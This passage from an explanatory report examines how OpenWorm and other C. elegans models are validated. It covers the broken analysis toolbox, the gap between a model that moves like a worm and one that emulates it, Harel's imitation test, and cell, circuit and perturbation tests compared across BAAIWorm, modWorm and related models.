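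The 2026 plan weakens the separation between tuning and testing that the 80% target required. *DD010* proposes using the five metrics to adjust Sibernetic's physical settings automatically, then judging the simulation by the same metrics against the same N2 baseline. A pass would show that the developers could tune the model to crawl at the right speed with the right bends. To test the model's predictions, they would need to set aside other features or recordings before tuning.

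### Repairing the toolbox

Before any of this can happen, someone has to get the toolbox working again. *DD010* describes it as broken on Python 3.12, and *DD021* expects much of the trouble to come from commands that newer versions of NumPy, a standard library for numerical work, no longer accept. The plan has eight tasks:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Test the toolbox on Python 3.12 | 4 |
| Update it for current versions of the libraries it uses | 8 |
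| Check that it reads WCON correctly | 4 |
| Fix its failing tests | 8 |
| Record the exact versions to use | 1 |
| Add it to the project's software package | 2 |
| Load a WCON file from Sibernetic | 2 |
| Run the whole comparison | 4 |

The estimate totals 33 hours, and *DD021* lists every task as "Not started". The post of validation maintainer, who would do most of the work, was vacant. The estimate leaves out the converter from particles to WCON, which *DD021* assigns to other parts of the project. *DD010* lists the script for the movement test and the script that would apply the pass marks as still to be created. A first real comparison would therefore take longer than 33 hours.

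The developers considered switching to Tierpsy Tracker, and OpenWorm already has its own copy of the code. But Tierpsy works from video, and they estimated that adapting it to simulated worms would take more than 60 hours. They decided to repair the toolbox instead, unless a trial of OpenWorm's copy showed that it could read WCON.

The toolbox was last updated on 28 April 2026, according to OpenWorm's list of repositories on GitHub, and the project's WCON repository and file viewer changed two days later. The dates don't show what changed or whether the toolbox now runs, and no comparison of a simulated worm with N2 is known to have followed.

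## What would a match in movement show about an emulation?

If OpenWorm's volunteers repaired the toolbox and the simulated worm came within 15% of N2 on all five metrics, they would know that their model crawls like a real worm, but not that it emulates one. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it turns the same inputs into the same outputs as the real system, by whatever means. An emulation must also produce those outputs through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail.

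Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. The diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. Similarly, a film of a worm holds far less information than the worm's nervous system. Five numbers describe most of a worm's posture in one frame, while its nervous system has about 5,000 chemical synapses, most of unknown strength. Many different combinations of synapse strengths could produce the same crawl.

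### The argument from behaviour

Szigeti and colleagues made OpenWorm's early case for judging a simulated worm by its behaviour. They treat macroscopic behaviour, meaning everything an observer can see from outside, as the end product of all the nervous system's activity. They argue that producing this behaviour is, to a close approximation, the nervous system's function. On this view, a model that behaves like the worm has captured what matters, even if it gets some internal process wrong.

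The argument also gives modellers a way to decide what to leave out. They can't simulate every molecule or know in advance which details affect behaviour. The project hoped to find out which do by swapping simple and detailed parts in and out of the model and seeing which behaviours remained.

The same paper calls a model that behaves identically to the worm "necessary, but not sufficient", because someone could model the movement directly without simulating the biology that produces it, much as AI researchers have pursued humanlike intelligence without simulating a brain. A biologist who had measured a neuron's voltage would find nothing in such a model to compare it with.

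### Harel's imitation game

The computer scientist David Harel proposed a more demanding test, adapted from Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a computer from a person by text alone. Physicists can check general relativity against the orbit of Mercury because the prediction and the observation are both plain numbers. No one has a complete definition of worm behaviour under all conditions, so Harel relies on an expert's ability to spot the difference. As Szigeti and colleagues describe it, the test has four steps:

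1. An expert chooses the conditions of an experiment and the quantities to measure.
2. Researchers run the experiment on a real worm and its equivalent on the virtual one, and give the expert both sets of measurements without labels.
3. The expert tries to identify the simulated data, using intuition or any statistical method.
4. If the expert can't do so reliably, the model passes for those conditions.

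Testing whether an expert can reliably tell a real worm from a simulated one takes many rounds, because an expert who guessed would be right half the time. Over 20 rounds, a guesser would get at least 15 right about 2% of the time. The test also needs control rounds in which both worms are real, since even N2 worms filmed at different times can be told apart.

A pass is provisional because the expert can look only for differences that biologists already know how to measure, and later research may reveal new ones. A pass is also stronger evidence when the test conditions are harder. Three-dimensional soil is a harder test than a plain Petri dish, and a long test could include learning and sleep-like states.

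OpenWorm did not plan to run the test but offered technical support to any group that wanted to. Szigeti and colleagues don't explicitly say why. They present the test as a way to think about verification, alongside the automated comparison of features, and note that scientists disagree about the Turing test's value.

Harel's expert can ask about more than movement, including the voltage of a particular neuron, which a model without neurons couldn't provide. Such a model can still do very well if the expert asks only about movement.

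### Worms without neurons

Costa, Ahamed and colleagues (2023), in *A Markovian dynamics for C. elegans behavior across scales*, built a purely statistical worm from films of 12 young N2 adults. Each film lasted 35 minutes and showed a worm on a plate without food. The team described the posture in every frame as a mix of five eigenworm shapes. They then built the model in three steps:

1. They cut the films into overlapping snippets of 11 frames, or about 0.7 seconds, and sorted these into 1,000 groups of similar movements.
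2. For each worm, they counted how often a snippet in one group led to each of the other groups 0.75 seconds later.
3. To simulate that worm, they repeatedly drew the next group at random, in proportion to those counts, and played a randomly chosen snippet from it.

This produces a sequence of postures but no travel. To get a path, the team calculated the drag on each part of the body, assuming that the surface resists sideways sliding more than lengthwise sliding. They set the ratio of sideways to lengthwise resistance at 30, the value that best reproduced the real worms' paths.

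The simulated worms reversed and turned at close to the real rates. They also switched at the right rates between "runs" of fairly straight crawling and "pirouettes", bouts of reversals and sharp turns that point a worm in a new direction. Like the real worms, they travelled almost straight over short periods and wandered randomly over longer ones. Each spread out across the plate at about the same rate as the worm it copied. Costa and colleagues call the simulated motion "effectively indistinguishable from real worm motion across a range of timescales".

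The team compared the model with the same 12 worms they built it from, and took its postures from films of those worms, so the match in posture is unsurprising. The match in paths over a minute or more is better evidence, because the counts cover steps of only 0.75 seconds. This model probably comes closer to OpenWorm's goal of being "statistically indistinguishable" from real worms than anything OpenWorm has published. It should pass the five metrics if the controls are worms filmed in the same conditions, but it can't show which neurons start a reversal.

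A match in movement is still useful for questions about movement itself. Costa and colleagues limited simulated worms to one type of movement at a time and calculated how likely each type was to lead them to food. Pirouettes and slow runs worked best close to the starting point, and fast runs worked best further away.

ElegansBot, introduced in *Development of equation of motion deciphering locomotion including omega turns* (2024), is a mechanical model rather than a statistical one. It represents the worm as a chain of 25 rigid rods, with a damped spring at each of the 24 joints. Each spring pulls its joint towards a target angle, and Newton's laws and friction determine where the chain goes.

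The developers gave the chain target angles that formed a simple travelling wave, with the wavelength and rhythm of a crawling worm. The chain moved at 0.208 mm per second, in line with published speeds for real worms. That speed and the wavelength, about 0.55 mm, fall within the ranges in OpenWorm's plan for the toolbox, while the frequency, about 0.63 bends per second, is just above its range. A chain of rods following a sine wave can therefore come close to passing much of OpenWorm's movement test.

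For more complicated movements, the target angles came from film of real worms. In one example, a worm backs away, makes an omega turn and crawls off. ElegansBot followed the real path well only after its developers changed the published friction values, which had given a poor match. They used one representative film out of 100. The journal *eLife*'s assessment calls the results for these less-studied behaviours "primarily qualitative" and questions the use of a flat model for a turn that happens in three dimensions.

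*The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) distinguishes between replaying recorded behaviour in a simulated body, which helps researchers infer quantities they can't measure, and generating behaviour from a hypothesis to compare with experiments. ElegansBot's turns are replays. They help researchers estimate forces, and suggest that the worm used nearly eight times as much power backing away as crawling forward. But because the bends came from the real worm, the match between the simulated and real paths tests the model of friction and doesn't test how a worm produces the bends.

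OpenWorm's 2018 crawl with c302 falls in between, because the modellers supplied part of the rhythm by hand. The more of the rhythm modellers supply, the less a match in movement would show about the simulated neurons.

### Harder tests of behaviour

One reply is to keep judging by behaviour but to test more of it. The statistical worm already fails one such test. Real worms change how often they make pirouettes in the period after they leave food, but the model's probabilities are fixed, so it does not reproduce this shift. Costa and colleagues suggest that probabilities that vary over time could capture it. A modeller could make similar repairs for each new set of films, so longer and more varied recordings make imitation harder but do not rule it out.

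A better test uses conditions that played no part in building the model. *Measuring human behavior through controlled perturbations* (2026) proposes this rule for models of human behaviour. For a worm, the new condition could be an unfamiliar stimulus, a mutation, or the destruction of chosen neurons (ablation). A model with named neurons predicts the effect of deleting one. The statistical worm has no neurons to delete, so its makers would have to film the altered animals and count again.

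The last of the four tiers of tests in OpenWorm's *DD010* works this way. The simulation has to get the direction of the effect right for at least 70% of published interventions, and the size within 30% for well-studied ones. For example:

- Destroying certain touch neurons removes the response to gentle touch.
- Destroying the AVA pair of neurons stops backward crawling.
- Silencing the B-class motor neurons stops forward crawling.
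- Disabling the calcium-channel gene *unc-2* slows the worm down.

The 70% threshold is easy to meet by chance when the list is short. If each effect could go one of two ways, random guessing would get at least 14 out of 20 right about 6% of the time, but at least three out of four about 31% of the time. All four effects above are also losses, so a model that moved badly after any damage would get them right. The plan has at least one case in which damage makes little difference, since a worm's throat keeps pumping after the loss of its pharyngeal neurons, but it needs more.

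Two of the six tests in OpenWorm's standard set take their expected results from BAAIWorm, a different simulation. These tests involve removing the neurons' branches and shuffling the positions of synapses. Matching the expected results would show that the two models agree, but both could still be wrong about worms.

### Tests of cells and circuits

*DD010* rejects testing by behaviour alone because errors inside a model can cancel out. If the simulated muscles are too weak and the motor neurons too active, for example, the worm may still crawl at the right speed. The other tiers could catch such errors:

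| Test | What OpenWorm would compare | Pass mark | What it could rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cells | One simulated neuron with electrical recordings | For example, resting voltage within 5 millivolts | Models without cells, or with cells whose errors cancel out |
| Circuit | How the activity of each pair of neurons is related | Correlation above 0.5 with the experimental pattern | Models that crawl while the wrong neurons are active |
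| Neuropeptides | How activity changes without these chemical signals | Correlation above 0.3 with the experimental change | Models that get the effect of these signals wrong |
| Perturbations | The effects of removing neurons or disabling genes | Right direction in at least 70% of cases | Models that move normally for the wrong reasons |

Only about seven of the worm's 128 classes of neuron have recordings suitable for a direct comparison in the single-cell test. For most of the others, the developers would check whether each neuron's simulated currents fit the genes it uses. For instance, a neuron that doesn't use the gene for a certain calcium channel should carry almost none of that channel's current. Gene activity is only a rough guide to the number of working channels, so a failure would produce a warning rather than block a change to the code. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that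 the neurons were connected correctly.

For the circuit test, the developers would run the simulated nervous system for 60 seconds without a stimulus. They would calculate how closely the calcium levels of each pair of neurons rise and fall together, then correlate the results with experimental data from Randi and colleagues (2023). The target is a correlation of 0.5, which means that one set accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other. *DD010* justifies this modest target by noting that separate recordings of real worms correlate at only 0.6–0.8.

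The test as written seems to compare two different things. *DD010* describes the experimental data as correlations during spontaneous activity, but its sample code loads measurements of "signal propagation". Zanichelli and colleagues explain that Randi's team activated individual neurons with light and recorded how other neurons responded. A fair comparison would require stimulating the simulated neurons one by one too. The experiment also covered 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head, which is at most about half of the 45,451 pairs that 302 neurons form.

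The neuropeptide test uses worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* that prevents them from releasing neuropeptides. The difference between their activity and that of normal worms shows what these signals contribute. Once OpenWorm's model includes neuropeptides, the developers would compare this difference with the difference between simulations with and without them.

The scripts for these tests, like the one for movement, did not yet exist in February 2026. Failing the circuit test would also block a change to the code. The perturbation test would best distinguish an emulation from an imitation, but it would be only advisory until the project's third phase, when failing it would block a change too.

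### How other worm models are judged

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, reuses some of OpenWorm's cell shapes and body model. Its 136 neurons receive feedback from the body and surroundings, unlike those in the version of OpenWorm that Sarma and colleagues described. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, BAAIWorm's developers checked five neurons against electrical recordings, compared the network's activity with calcium imaging, and showed that the simulated worm could zigzag towards a chemical source.

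The network's correlations had a mean squared error of 0.076 against the imaging data, or a typical error of about 0.28 per pair on a scale from −1 to 1. The developers had tuned the connections to reproduce recorded activity, so this error measures the model's fit more than its ability to predict. It also can't be converted into OpenWorm's correlation score. When the developers removed synapses or the neurons' branches in the model, the simulated worm moved forward less well. These results are predictions until someone finds a way to test them in animals.

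*Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (Kim, Florman and colleagues, 2025) goes further in testing perturbations. Its system, modWorm, simulates 279 neurons, and the basic version does not adjust individual neurons or synapses to fit behaviour. Applying a travelling wave of force directly to the simulated body gave an average posture error of about 20%. When the team passed the same wave through the simulated nervous system, the error fell to 4.6% for forward movement and 3.6% for backward movement, within the 6.7% range for real worms. The nervous system therefore improved the postures, but the wave still came from outside, and these results are for the best-fitting rhythm.

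The team then simulated touch by stimulating the relevant neurons, removed others, and compared the effects with published experiments on live worms. The results broadly agreed in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was the response to a harsh touch near the tail, where removing the PVC neurons reversed the direction of real worms but not of the simulated one. As a control, which OpenWorm's planned list mostly lacks, the team also removed random pairs of neurons, and this made no difference on average.

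The model also predicted something that the earlier touch experiments had not reported. Biologists have traditionally classed the AVA neurons as controlling backward movement, but simulated worms without them struggled to move forward after a gentle touch on the tail. To check this, Kim and colleagues destroyed AVA in live worms. These worms averaged 19 microns per second after the touch, close to the 13 in simulated worms without AVA and far below the roughly 142 in simulated worms with it. Of the 26 live worms, 16 also moved backward for at least a second, as the simulated worms did in about half the runs. Other researchers had already suggested that AVA contributes to forward movement. Even so, this result is much stronger evidence for a model's wiring than a normal crawl, because no model without neurons could have made the prediction.

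*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (Cohen and Dunkel, 2026) presents a model that uses recorded neural activity instead of simulating it. The model infers from recordings of 12 neurons whether the worm is moving forward, reversing or turning to one side, and generates matching postures. Cohen and Dunkel built it from less than ten minutes of data and tested it on two minutes they had set aside. The predicted sequence of behaviours broadly agreed with the real one. This test was short, but fairer than comparing the model with its own training data.

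The model shows that those neurons carry enough information to predict movement. It doesn't show how they cause it, because the model has no connections between neurons, and each neuron's activity depends only on what the worm is doing. Two neurons that are both active during reversals will be correlated in the model even though neither affects the other. A model without a circuit might therefore pass OpenWorm's circuit test, which is based on correlations, but it would have no basis for predicting how removing one neuron affects the others. Cohen and Dunkel also calculated patterns of activity that should steer a worm along a chosen path. Trying those patterns in live worms would test whether the model can be used to control movement as well as predict it.

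These models are hard to rank because each team chose its own tests. Zanichelli and colleagues see the lack of standard criteria as a problem across brain emulation, and call for tests that combine neural activity, behaviour in a body, and responses to controlled perturbations. Separately, they grade how much of the biology a model includes, such as its connections, cell types, chemical signalling and ability to change with experience. A model must reach a minimum standard to count as an emulation, but reaching it doesn't show that the model is accurate.

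They also reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of an animal's neurons. modWorm qualifies, with 279 of the worm's 302 neurons, and BAAIWorm does not, with 136. But BAAIWorm's neurons are far more detailed, with branches and 14 types of ion channel, while modWorm's basic version uses a simple linear rule for what happens inside each cell. None of the models that Zanichelli and colleagues rated, for any species, scored highly on every measure.
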